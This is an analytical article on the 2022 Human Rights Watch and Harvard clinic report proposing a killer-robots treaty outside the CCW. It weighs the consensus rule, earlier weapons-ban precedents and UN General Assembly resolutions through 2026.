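# "An Agenda for Action": the 2022 proposal to negotiate a killer robots treaty outside the CCW

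## What did the report propose, and why did it want to leave the CCW?

An autonomous weapons system, once activated, uses sensor data to select and attack targets without further human action. Campaigners call such weapons "killer robots". Governments have discussed them since 2014 at meetings of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. In November 2022, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *An Agenda for Action*, a 40-page report that called on governments to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons outside the CCW.

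The CCW is a framework treaty whose protocols each restrict one kind of weapon, such as incendiary weapons or blinding lasers. A new protocol would be the ordinary way to cover autonomous weapons. In October 2022 the convention had 126 parties. They meet every year and, normally every five years, hold a Review Conference that can set the terms of future work. Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all the parties, has led the discussion of autonomous weapons. It works under a mandate, an agreed text that sets out what the group may do, for how long and for what purpose.

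All these bodies decide by consensus, which a 2005 UN legal opinion defined as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority". A single government can therefore block a proposal that the other 125 support.

### The authors and the treaty they want

Bonnie Docherty, a senior arms researcher at Human Rights Watch who also teaches at the Harvard clinic, was the report's lead author, and seven of the clinic's students helped research and write it. They were not neutral about a treaty. Human Rights Watch co-founded Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigned for new international law and had more than 190 member organizations in 67 countries, according to the press release issued with the report (Human Rights Watch, 2022). Most of the report is therefore about where and how to negotiate a treaty, with little on whether one is desirable.

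Human Rights Watch (2021) and the clinic had suggested leaving the CCW a year earlier, in *Crunch Time on Killer Robots*, a briefing paper for the Sixth Review Conference of December 2021. They asked the parties to open negotiations on a protocol or, if they could not agree on that, to start negotiating elsewhere. On the most viable path to a protocol, the GGE would recommend negotiations, the Review Conference would adopt a mandate for them, and the parties would then negotiate and adopt a text. Every step required consensus, and the paper described success as unlikely. It ended with a short comparison of the alternatives. After the conference failed to open negotiations, negotiating elsewhere became the main subject of the 2022 report.

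The treaty would ban autonomous weapons systems that inherently lack meaningful human control and those that target people. It would also require states to keep all other autonomous weapons under meaningful human control. "Meaningful human control" means the degree of human judgment over the use of force that treaty supporters want the law to require. Human Rights Watch interprets this to mean that the technology must be understandable, predictable and limited in space and time. A weapon whose operator could not foresee what it would attack would fall under the first ban. A weapon that attacked only vehicles or missiles could stay legal, within limits. Diplomats call this combination of bans and regulation the two-track approach.

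The phrase "killer robot" tends to blur the proposed treaty's design. The press release describes all autonomous weapons as operating without meaningful human control, which would put them all under the first ban and leave the third part with nothing to regulate. Human Rights Watch's 2021 paper has a wider definition that fits the treaty better, covering any system in which sensor processing rather than a person determines the target. The same paper gives the main reasons for wanting new law. A machine would struggle to recognize that a soldier is trying to surrender, a commander could escape responsibility for an attack he could not predict, and states might race one another to build the weapons.

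### The case against the CCW

Docherty and her students drew their evidence from the GGE session and Review Conference of December 2021 and the GGE sessions of March and July 2022. They relied heavily on the conference reports of Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament program of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which are cited in 33 of the 46 footnotes to their chapter on the CCW. The official record, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022), lists the League and Human Rights Watch as members of the same campaign delegation. Reaching Critical Will's reporting is detailed but partisan. In *Weapons don't save lives*, for example, Acheson (2022) accused Russia and the United States of using the CCW as "an arms fair".

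The yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute is more detached, though it too relies on Reaching Critical Will in places. Bruun's chapter, *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, covers 2021, and Boulanin's chapter of the same title, published the following year, covers 2022. Together with the official record, these chapters confirm the main events and correct the report at several points.

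Docherty first complains that the CCW's parties have no common purpose, and papers submitted to the GGE in 2022 show how widely they disagreed. The United States, with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, proposed voluntary principles and good practices. The UK also suggested a manual on how international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to these weapons. Russia opposed any new rules and argued that autonomous weapons are free of human weaknesses such as revenge and panic. But ten governments, including Argentina, the Philippines and Palestine, proposed a "roadmap" towards a new protocol, and in July an overlapping group submitted a draft of the protocol.

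Human Rights Watch is less exact about the size of the two camps. It writes that the "vast majority" of CCW parties want a legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or protocol rather than voluntary guidelines, and elsewhere puts support at more than 70 states. Acheson (2022), in *We will not weaponise our way out of horror*, quotes the campaign's count of 70 CCW parties. On that count, supporters make up 56 percent of the membership, which is a majority but not a vast one. Not all members attended the talks either, as the official list of participants for 2022 includes only 73 parties.

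The report also treats support for the two-track approach, which would prohibit some systems and regulate others, as support for a treaty. Boulanin distinguishes the two. China and a group of European states that included France and Germany favoured the two-track approach, but their papers did not expressly ask for a binding instrument. American delegates acknowledged that their voluntary proposal and the two-track approach could coexist. The head of the US delegation repeatedly said that "form should follow function", meaning that states should settle what the limits are before choosing a legal form for them. States therefore agreed more on substance than Docherty's picture of irreconcilable camps suggests, but fewer of them backed a treaty than the report implies.

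The CCW decides by consensus rather than by vote, so such divisions can block a decision, and Human Rights Watch calls consensus the "primary difficulty". In December 2021 the GGE was due to send recommendations to the Review Conference. Its Belgian chair proposed a political declaration and a mandate to work towards an "instrument" on the regulation of weapons systems. Several delegations wanted to negotiate a treaty instead. Others, including the United States, feared that the word "instrument" prejudged the outcome, while Russia wanted to renew the old mandate unchanged. The group reached no agreement on substance, and Bruun recounts that the chair's text survived only as his own summary.

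The Review Conference met the following week and instructed the GGE to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". This wording does not rule out a treaty, since it mentions the CCW's existing protocols as an example, but it does not commit anyone to negotiate one. Sixteen states, including Germany, Mexico and South Africa, protested in a joint statement that governments should invoke consensus to protect their positions only "responsibly and seldom". The American delegation defended the consensus rule. According to *Multilateralism vs. consensus in the quest for a mandate* (Acheson, 2021), the delegation argued that the essence of multilateralism is recognizing differences and continuing to work until everyone agrees.

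The GGE's March 2022 session opened less than two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia refused to let the group adopt its agenda, saying that sanctions kept Russian experts from travelling to Geneva. Switzerland replied that its travel rules would not keep Russian officials out. The UK pointed out that it had not held up the Review Conference in December when pandemic restrictions kept it from attending. The argument took up two of the session's five days, a fifth of the group's time for the year. The chair, Flávio Soares Damico of Brazil, then made the session informal, and the group did not adopt its agenda until 25 July.

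Human Rights Watch dismisses the three remaining days because informal sessions "lacked procedural significance", but Boulanin notes that the informal format allowed some substantive exchange on the written proposals. The clinic's team and Reaching Critical Will could not judge the informal sessions first-hand, because both were following online and the webcast stopped when the sessions began.

In July the chair presented a draft report that described where states agreed on limits and human control. By the last evening, objections had led to the removal of its substance. In *Road to nowhere*, Acheson (2022) complained that the GGE had "simply rolled over" its mandate; the only notable change was a recommendation to "intensify" the consideration of proposals.

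The report attributes the blocking to major military powers, above all Russia, but also the United States, India, Israel and the UK. Boulanin names Russia, India and Cuba as the chief opponents of the 2021 draft and the persistent critics of the 2022 draft. Cuba is not a major military power, and Bruun counts it among the supporters of a binding instrument. Docherty mentions Cuba only as a critic of Russia's claims about panic. Cuba's opposition to the drafts weakens her account of whom the veto serves, but not her case against the veto.

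The complaint about deadlines has the weakest evidence. The CCW's parties had set no date by which the GGE must produce a text, and they could renew its mandate indefinitely. Human Rights Watch illustrates the effect with a July 2022 dispute over the next year's timetable. Germany proposed 20 days of meetings for 2023, and 14 states, including the United States and the UK, spoke in support. Russia and a few others disagreed, and the group left the choice between 10 and 20 days to the parties' annual meeting in November. The GGE's meetings had already been cut from 20 days in 2021, more than in any earlier year, to 10 in 2022, but the report describes the 10-day option for 2023 as a cut from 20. The dispute is another example of how a single objector can block agreement under consensus. It gives little reason to think that a deadline alone would have helped, because the same objector could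 block agreement until the deadline passed.

Docherty's remaining complaint is about threats to inclusivity, meaning who may take part. On 28 July 2022 Russia and India interrupted a nongovernmental organization that was commenting on the draft report. Russia argued that under the rules of procedure such organizations were observers and had no right to propose changes to a text. Austria, Chile, Mexico, the United States and others defended the speaker, and the chair let the organization continue. The next evening, when the meeting moved to another room without interpreters, Russia tried to make civil society leave altogether, and the chair again refused. Boulanin notes that procedural fights like these took a good deal of time away from the proposals. The informal format in March did exclude people, since no one could take part without traveling to Geneva.

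Human Rights Watch sees another link between inclusivity and consensus. Every state formally has the same veto, but the report argues that a small state that blocks a decision risks alienating allies it depends on, while a major power can block one without hesitation.

### Four recommendations and two routes

Each recommendation addresses one of the complaints. A new process should start from a common purpose, with every negotiating state committed in good faith to creating new law. It should settle both procedure and substance by majority vote, set a clear and ambitious deadline for adopting the treaty, and admit a wide range of states, UN agencies, international institutions and nongovernmental organizations. Human Rights Watch expects majority voting to help largely because states that know others can outvote them have a reason to compromise, even if nobody calls a vote.

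The first and last recommendations are in tension. The process would be open to every state, but only to those that accept its aim in advance, and the report advises states that are "not fully dedicated" to stay out and join later if they choose. That would avoid the obstruction seen in Geneva, but it would probably also leave out Russia, the United States and other developers of the weapons, whose presence is the usual argument for the CCW. Docherty replies that a strong treaty would stigmatize the weapons and so influence even the states that refused to sign, and much of her proposal depends on whether she is right.

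She also had to persuade governments that wanted regulation but did not want to leave the CCW. Some told the authors in private that starting a rival process would look like bad faith towards the CCW. Article 36's *Continued CCW failure makes an alternative process on autonomous weapons more likely* (2022) reports that Norway, the Netherlands and Germany considered the CCW the only appropriate forum. Human Rights Watch answered that the goal mattered more than the forum and that outside negotiations would not prevent the GGE from continuing. It also pointed out that the guiding principles the GGE agreed in 2019 call the CCW "an appropriate framework", not the only one. Brazil, Chile and Mexico, by contrast, had said as early as December 2021 that they were willing to consider a path outside the CCW, according to Klare's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* (2022).

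The report offers such governments two routes. In a standalone process, which Docherty also calls "independent", a group of willing states runs the negotiations outside the UN, as with the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. In a General Assembly process, a majority vote of the UN General Assembly starts the negotiations, as with the nuclear weapons ban.

In 2021, Human Rights Watch had compared a standalone treaty process with one started by the UN General Assembly. A treaty from the General Assembly carries the authority of the UN and is harder for opponents to dismiss. However, it takes longer to reach the negotiating stage, and in the nuclear case civil society had no access to the rooms where states worked out the text. Human Rights Watch leaned towards a standalone process at the time, writing that it might prove "the most inclusive and efficient alternative". The 2022 report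 repeats the criticism of the closed rooms but drops the preference, recommending an "independent or UNGA-initiated process". It names no government to lead either one.

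## Do the landmine, cluster munition and nuclear ban treaties support the proposal?

Docherty bases her recommendations on the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons of 2017. In each case, governments had grown frustrated with a forum that worked by consensus. They negotiated the first two treaties in standalone processes, known as the Ottawa and Oslo Processes, and the third through the UN General Assembly.

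### How governments made the three treaties

In the mid-1990s landmines were killing and maiming civilians in Afghanistan, Angola and Cambodia. UN agencies, the Red Cross and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of nongovernmental organizations, wanted a total ban. The CCW's First Review Conference, which ended in 1996, only tightened the convention's restrictions on mines.

Canada then invited governments to a meeting in Ottawa in October 1996. To take part, a government had to endorse a draft declaration calling for urgent negotiations on a ban. Human Rights Watch counts 75 "pro-ban" states at the meeting. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), a newsletter article, gives 50 states and 24 observers, which suggests that about a third of those present had not yet committed themselves. As the meeting closed, Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, challenged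 the governments to return by the end of 1997 to sign a treaty.

After further meetings in Vienna, Bonn, Johannesburg and Brussels, the organizers set a second entry condition. Only states that signed the Brussels Declaration, a promise to conclude a treaty by the end of the year, could participate fully in the final negotiations in Oslo. Other governments, UN agencies, the Red Cross and the campaign could attend as observers. A two-thirds majority could change the draft text. About 120 states negotiated for less than three weeks and adopted the treaty on 18 September 1997, within a year of Axworthy's challenge. It bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines and gives each party four years to destroy its stocks and ten to clear its minefields.

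Norway followed the same model for cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area. Many of these fail to explode and later kill people, as mines do. In 2003 the CCW's parties had adopted a protocol on clearing up explosives after a war, but it did not address the effects of a cluster attack itself. Israel used the weapons heavily in Lebanon in 2006, a few months before the CCW's Third Review Conference. At the conference, several states proposed negotiating a protocol on cluster munitions, but China, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States were among those that refused. On the last day Norway announced that it would start its own process.

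In February 2007, 46 states endorsed a declaration in Oslo that set the end of 2008 as the deadline for a ban on cluster munitions. More than 100 took part in the conferences that followed in Lima, Vienna and Wellington. Norway and six partners, including Austria, Ireland and Mexico, wrote the drafts and revised them after each conference. They avoided the practice, often used in UN negotiations, of working from a text that shows every rival wording in brackets, including the weakest. To negotiate in Dublin in May 2008, a state had to endorse another declaration and accept the group's draft as the starting point. The two-thirds rule applied again. On 30 May, 15 months after the Oslo meeting, 107 states adopted the convention by acclamation. Campaigners and survivors took part throughout with nearly the same standing as governments, though they could not formally propose wording.

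The nuclear treaty grew out of frustration with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, whose parties also decide by consensus. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what nuclear explosions do to people and the environment, and 127 states signed a pledge to work towards a ban. At their 2015 review conference, the Non-Proliferation Treaty's parties failed to agree on a final declaration. The General Assembly then set up a working group, which recommended negotiations. In December 2016 the Assembly voted by 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to call a conference to negotiate a ban. Human Rights Watch gives the vote as 123 in favour, but that was the October tally in the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee.

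The resolution stated the aim of the nuclear ban negotiations. Any UN member could attend, this time without signing a declaration first, but the nuclear-armed states stayed away. Delegations met for a week in March 2017 and three weeks in June and July, and adopted the treaty on 7 July.

Docherty writes that the three processes took between seven and 15 months. Seven months is right for the nuclear treaty if counted from the Assembly's resolution, but the treaty's supporters had spent about four years working to reach that stage. Governments kept both the Red Cross and campaigners out of the closing talks, and Docherty calls their exclusion "a serious omission".

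### What the voting rule achieved

The nuclear treaty is the only one of the three that needed a vote. Of the 124 states that took part, 122 voted in favour, the Netherlands voted against and one abstained. If abstentions do not count, a two-thirds majority was 82 of 123 votes, so the treaty would have passed even if 41 states had voted against it. Under consensus, the Dutch vote alone would have blocked the treaty. The abstention would not have, because a state that abstains does not object.

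The vote count for the nuclear ban treaty supports Docherty's point about the veto. It offers little evidence about how to overcome the opposition of major powers, because only one state openly opposed the treaty at the negotiations and the nuclear-armed states stayed away. Under consensus, they would have had a strong reason to attend, since any one of them could have blocked the text. Majority voting therefore made the treaty easier to adopt, but it may also have made a boycott more attractive.

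Nobody used the two-thirds rule in the other two cases. Docherty claims that the possibility of a vote encouraged compromise. This is plausible but hard to test, because the declarations had already kept out most of the governments that would have objected, and their absence may have done more than the rule to make agreement possible without a vote.

The best evidence for her view comes from the United States, which joined the landmine talks in 1997. American negotiators asked for a geographic exception, looser definitions and reservations that would have delayed the treaty's entry into force. They had no veto, so they had to persuade other governments. They failed, and the United States never joined the treaty. Human Rights Watch credits the campaign's lobbying for the American defeat, but the lobbying would probably have achieved less under consensus, because the United States could have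 held out for its changes.

The cluster munitions case is more encouraging. The United Kingdom opposed a CCW protocol in 2006 but later joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Docherty lists the UK among the states that opposed a binding protocol on autonomous weapons in 2021, but a government that resists a treaty in one forum may accept it in another.

### Three successes and no failures

Docherty looks for what three successful processes had in common. She does not examine any that had similar features and achieved less, so she cannot show that those features produced the success. She could have compared them with the work on explosive weapons in populated areas that an Irish-led group of states finished outside the CCW in November 2022, the month her report appeared. Those states sought only a political declaration and produced one, so leaving the CCW does not by itself lead to binding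 law.

"An Agenda for Action" also omits the CCW's own 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons from its case studies. The ban is a close precedent in one respect, because governments agreed on it before the weapons were in general use. Any party could have vetoed it, but none did. The United States first opposed the ban and then became one of its main supporters. Few armies saw much need for the weapon, and consensus worked because the major powers were willing to do without it. That supports Docherty's pessimism about the CCW, since several of the same powers are developing autonomous weapons. It also suggests that military demand for a weapon matters more than the forum, and a new forum would not reduce that demand.

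In 2020, two German political scientists, Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, had questioned the analogy with earlier bans. They compared the campaign against killer robots with those against landmines and blinding lasers and concluded that it was copying a strategy that did not fit. *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, a summary from Rosert's institute in Hamburg, IFSH, gives their central claim that autonomous weapons, unlike others, cannot be banned as a category. A government can count and destroy mines, but autonomy is a function that many different weapons can have, and whether a particular drone or gun selects its own targets may depend on its software or on how its crew has set it. Parties to the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million mines. A treaty on autonomous weapons could hardly produce a figure like that, and outsiders would find it harder to check whether governments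 were complying.

Rosert and Sauer also doubted the argument that the weapons are unlawful because they cannot tell civilians from soldiers. Campaigners had used it successfully against mines and cluster munitions, whose survivors could testify to the harm. In 2022 autonomous weapons had no comparable group of known victims. The argument also depends on the state of the technology. As Rosert and Sauer point out in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, it makes the weapons acceptable once people believe the weapons can make the distinction. They recommended putting first the argument from human dignity, that a machine should not decide to kill a person, however accurate it is. Instead of a ban, they favoured a duty to keep weapons under human control. They also advised against leaving the CCW and suggested that campaigners press it to decide by majority vote.

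The 2022 proposal answers part of this criticism. Docherty's treaty includes a general duty of human control, she cites human dignity among her reasons for it, and one of its two bans depends on whether a weapon targets people, regardless of its technology. Compliance would still be difficult to check. The CCW would serve her purpose well if it made decisions by vote, but the governments that benefit from the veto would have to give it up.

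Timing is another difference. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* notes that opponents of mines and of cluster munitions each left the CCW after one failed review conference. The campaign against killer robots stayed for two conference cycles, which the article attributes partly to the pandemic. Canada offered to lead talks outside the CCW within months of the failure on mines, and Norway did so on the same day as the failure on cluster munitions. By November 2022, nearly a year after the Sixth Review Conference, no government had done the same for autonomous weapons.

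### Legitimacy

Some governments feared that a treaty made outside the UN would carry less authority. Docherty replies that UN agencies took an active part in the Ottawa and Oslo Processes, and that the secretary-general is the depositary of both resulting treaties, receives the parties' reports and convenes their meetings. She adds that in October 2022 the Mine Ban Treaty had 164 parties, compared with 126 for the CCW and between 96 and 119 for the CCW's individual protocols.

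The membership figures are conclusive for the landmine treaty but weaker for the other two. The Convention on Cluster Munitions had 110 parties, fewer than the CCW, and the nuclear treaty had 68. Of the three, the General Assembly initiated only the nuclear treaty, so UN origins evidently do not guarantee wide membership. Membership probably depends more on what states have to give up. The totals also don't show which states are missing. China, Russia and the United States all belong to the CCW, but none of them has joined any of the three treaties Docherty uses as models.

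### Major powers

This absence underlies the next objection, that a treaty on autonomous weapons would do little good without the states that are building them. Docherty answers that some of those states might join the negotiations. More than half of the countries that stockpiled cluster munitions took part in the Oslo Process, as did two-thirds of those that had produced or used them. If others stayed away, she argues, the remaining states could write stronger rules, and stigma would still influence the absent states.

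For a long time the record on landmines supported her. Human Rights Watch (2024) still cited falling production and a "virtual end to transfers" of antipersonnel mines. Global Rift reports that even the major powers outside the treaty largely avoided using them for years, though it also quotes Ukraine's foreign ministry as saying that Russia had used them extensively since 2014.

The evidence since then is much less favourable. In November 2024, while the landmine treaty's parties were holding a review conference in Cambodia, survivors there protested against an American decision to send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine (Human Rights Watch, 2025). Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland then left the treaty, the first countries to do so. Poland's departure, the last, took effect on 20 February 2026. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that the five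 cited the "security situation in our region". Ukraine, still a party, told the UN that it was suspending the treaty, which the treaty does not allow. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines found that Ukraine had been using mines, and found new use by Russia, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran.

The treaty's total membership has fallen only slightly. It had 166 parties in 2025, counting the five that were leaving, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025). Lebanon has joined since, and MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) puts the total at 162, two fewer than when Docherty wrote. But the five that left face the same threat and are among the states most likely to fight an enemy that uses mines.

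The Convention on Cluster Munitions has lost one party, Lithuania, whose withdrawal took effect in March 2025. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that at least 47 countries condemned the withdrawal. Other countries have joined, and the convention now has 112 parties, two more than in October 2022. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) found no confirmed use by any party since governments adopted the convention in 2008. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, which are not parties, all used cluster munitions between mid-2025 and mid-2026.

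The trade in cluster munitions has also revived. The United States announced at least seven transfers to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024, and in 2026 both it and Turkey disclosed plans to send more. Mines Action Canada (2026), a member of the campaign, describes a particularly clear reversal in Israel, which announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making cluster munitions but has since resumed production under a three-year contract with the US Department of Defense. The 2020 halt would once have counted as evidence of stigma, but it now looks more like a pause that ended when demand returned.

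The nuclear treaty gives the argument even less support. It had 73 parties by September 2024, up from 68 two years earlier, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. Docherty writes that the treaty has strengthened norms against nuclear weapons, but does not name a nuclear-armed government that has changed its policy because of it.

These treaties seem to restrain most of their members. They also seem to restrain some governments outside them, but less so when those governments expect a major war. Docherty's reply to the objection about major powers was reasonable in 2022 but is weaker now. Keeping those powers inside a treaty does not guarantee restraint either. Russia is a party to the CCW's amended landmine protocol but has still mined Ukraine on a vast scale.

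Campaigners have acknowledged the problem. In a statement from the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025), one campaigner linked Lithuania's exit to the later withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty and warned of a "domino effect". Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, which worked on Docherty's report, addressed the difficulties in *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide to campaigning "in challenging times".

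### Security

Diplomats often describe the CCW as a place that balances humanitarian concerns against security, and some feared that a new process would neglect security. Docherty replies that supporters of a treaty take security seriously. They have warned that autonomous weapons could start an arms race, spread to armed groups and speed up wars. She adds that the existing law of armed conflict mainly governs how armies use weapons, while a treaty could also limit development and production, where an arms race begins.

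All of this concerns the dangers that the weapons create. The governments in question were at least as likely to worry about having to defend themselves without a weapon that their enemies have. Docherty does not answer that worry, which led Russia's neighbours to abandon the mine ban.

The proposed treaty would restrict countries like Poland and Finland less than the Mine Ban Treaty does in one respect, since it would not ban the whole class of weapon. But it would still ban autonomous weapons that target people, so they would again have to give up a weapon that Russia could keep.

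## Did the UN General Assembly take over the negotiations?

The General Assembly took up autonomous weapons shortly before Docherty's report appeared, but four years later it had not opened negotiations on a treaty. In October 2022 Austria read a joint statement on the weapons to its First Committee on behalf of 70 states. According to *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), by Stop Killer Robots, the committee's concerted attention to the subject began with that statement.

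### Conferences and a deadline

Governments also met outside the UN. Costa Rica held a regional conference on autonomous weapons in 2023, and Luxembourg, the Philippines and Trinidad and Tobago held others the same year. Sierra Leone followed in April 2024. At the end of that month Austria hosted governments from all regions at a Vienna conference called "Humanity at the Crossroads". These meetings were rather like those that preceded the landmine and cluster munitions treaties, but no host invited the others to negotiate a treaty, as Canada and Norway had done. A year after the Vienna conference, Stop Killer Robots wrote that states had not agreed a mandate to negotiate in any forum.

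In 2023 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, proposed the best-known deadline when they jointly called on states to negotiate a legally binding instrument by 2026. They had no power to bind states to that date. Docherty had also recommended a deadline, but one that the negotiating states would set for themselves.

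The UN and the Red Cross renewed the call in August 2026, with four months of the period left. The Irish Times, in *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026), quoted the warning that "we are now dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". In November Guterres sent a video message to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference. *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that he urged the delegates to move towards negotiating a binding instrument. He had wanted them to finish those negotiations that year.

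### The resolutions of 2023, 2024 and 2025

Austria submitted the first resolution in October 2023, asking the secretary-general to collect the views of states and report on them. The First Committee adopted it on 1 November by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The official record, the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023), lists Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia as opposed. China and Israel abstained, and the United States voted in favour. The committee also voted separately on 11 of the paragraphs. No state opposed the one requesting the report, though Russia abstained on it.

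The full Assembly passed the text on 22 December as resolution 78/241, with 152 votes in favour according to Podar's *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* (2024). Guterres's report is dated 1 July 2024. According to its opening summary, reproduced in WFUNA's *WIMUN New York 2026 Study Guide* (2025), the report summarises governments' submissions on definitions, risks and possible benefits, then gives the secretary-general's own conclusions. He again asked for a treaty by 2026.

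The second resolution ordered informal consultations in New York, open to every UN member. *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (Stop Killer Robots, 2024) gives the committee's vote on 5 November 2024 as 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions. The Assembly adopted the text on 2 December as resolution 79/62, and *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2024) records 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. India had moved from opposing to abstaining. The five extra votes in favour came from states such as Botswana and Grenada, which Podar lists as voting yes in the Assembly. The differences between the two totals probably reflect which states were present more than any change of opinion.

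In 2025 the committee approved a third resolution with 156 votes in favour (Stop Killer Robots, 2025), and the Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/57. After two years of running its own inquiry, the Assembly ordered neither a report nor further consultations. *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2025) only encourages states to "conduct further exchanges" and leaves the next step to the CCW's parties in Geneva. Its main request is that they complete the elements of an instrument that the GGE was drafting, "with a view to future negotiations". It also notes a remark by Guterres that the CCW's work was moving in the right direction.

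### What New York added

The consultations took place on 12 and 13 May 2025. All 193 UN members, dozens more than belong to the CCW, could now discuss the weapons on an equal footing. Russia had argued in its explanation of vote, published as the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), that the GGE already admitted states outside the CCW and that talks in New York would have no "added value". Russia had a point about access, since Brazil, which voted for the first resolution and had chaired the GGE, also described the group as open in practice, with observer states and nongovernmental organizations playing an active part.

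The range of topics was a bigger change. Delegates in Geneva concentrate on international humanitarian law, but in New York they held separate sessions on legal, humanitarian, security, technological and ethical questions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). Stop Killer Robots (2024) had supported the resolution partly because it allowed discussion of human rights law, international criminal law and the use of the weapons outside armed conflict.

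Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic made the case for this wider scope in April 2025, in *A Hazard to Human Rights*, again written by Docherty. She argued that governments would also use autonomous weapons in policing and border control, where the rules on force are stricter than in war. Under the right to life, the police may kill only when it is necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Docherty doubted that a machine could judge this in unforeseen situations. She considered the weapons incompatible with the right to peaceful assembly, because they would struggle to tell peaceful protesters from violent ones and the threat of their use could deter people from protesting.

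The other four concerns were privacy, discrimination, the right to a remedy and human dignity. Developers of AI-based weapons would probably need mass surveillance to train and test them. Biased algorithms could put some groups at greater risk, and victims might find nobody a court could hold responsible. The dignity objection applies even to a machine that never made a mistake, because it would kill people without understanding the value of a life. According to the report, as quoted by Common Dreams, a progressive news site, this critique "is not focused on the systems generating the wrong outcomes".

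Several of these arguments are predictions about technology, which a government could answer by building a better weapon. Russia told the First Committee that autonomous weapons can make fewer errors than human operators. That reply does not address the dignity argument, which Rosert and Sauer preferred. The point about policing matters most for the choice of forum, though, because a treaty written only for war could leave police free to use weapons that armies are banned from using.

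Some governments also objected to addressing human rights in the General Assembly's First Committee. India said it voted against a preambular paragraph of the 2024 resolution because human rights law and criminal law were outside the committee's remit (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, *India’s Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING) Conventional Weapons Cluster 79 UNGA First Committee*, 2024). The majority disagreed, and the 2025 resolution affirms that human rights law applies to autonomous weapons.

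### The vote of 29 October 2026

The First Committee passed the fourth resolution three weeks before the Review Conference, by 163 votes to 5 with 9 abstentions. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Of these five, only Belarus and Russia had opposed the 2023 text. Israel and North Korea had abstained, and the United States had voted for it. The United States may have changed its vote partly because of its new administration, but the resolution had changed too. In 2023 the Americans welcomed a report that could help the GGE, and said the time was not right to negotiate a binding instrument.

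The 163 votes in favour were 97 percent of those cast for or against. The General Assembly ignores abstentions when calculating a two-thirds majority, so 112 votes would have been enough for one. Even if all nine abstaining states had voted no, 92 percent would have been in favour. The 2016 resolution that opened negotiations on the nuclear ban treaty passed with 76 percent of the votes cast for or against.

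However, the 2016 resolution called a conference to negotiate a treaty, while the 2026 text asks the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems" and does not start negotiations in the General Assembly. The CCW's parties can ignore this request, and Russia, the United States and Israel can each veto a mandate to negotiate there.

The word "instrument" also leaves open whether the result must be binding. In 2021 the United States feared that the word implied a binding result, but since 2023 the GGE's mandate has referred to an instrument "without prejudging its nature". A government that wanted only voluntary guidelines could therefore vote for the 2026 resolution without contradicting itself.

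Campaigners' own figures indicate that some governments voted for the resolution without supporting a treaty. Campaigners put the number of states that favour a treaty at about 130, and *A Hazard to Human Rights* counted at least 129. Unless that list has grown a good deal since April 2025, more than 30 governments voted for the resolution without being on it. At the Review Conference in November, Stop Killer Robots gave a lower number in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but fewer states belong to the CCW than to the UN.

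About 130 states would still be two-thirds of the UN's membership, and more than the number that voted to open the nuclear negotiations. A shortage of governments that want a treaty is therefore unlikely to be why the Assembly has not started talks. But a government can want a treaty without wanting the Assembly to negotiate it.

### Why supporters pressed the CCW and did not replace it

When they explained their votes in 2023, many treaty supporters said they wanted a CCW protocol. Argentina recalled that it had already proposed one. Pakistan also wanted a protocol and saw the Assembly as a way to hear from the wider UN membership. South Africa voted for the resolution but abstained on the request for a report, citing the cost and the need to respect the GGE's work.

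Brazil's position is the most telling, because in 2021 it had been willing to consider a path outside the CCW. It supported the 2023 resolution on the understanding that the GGE "might benefit from fresher views coming from a wider audience". At the same meeting it said it had stayed out of the Oslo Process on cluster munitions because it considered that process inconsistent with strengthening the CCW. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to negotiate "within the CCW" on the basis of the GGE's draft. A year later more than 70 states supported this use of the draft, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

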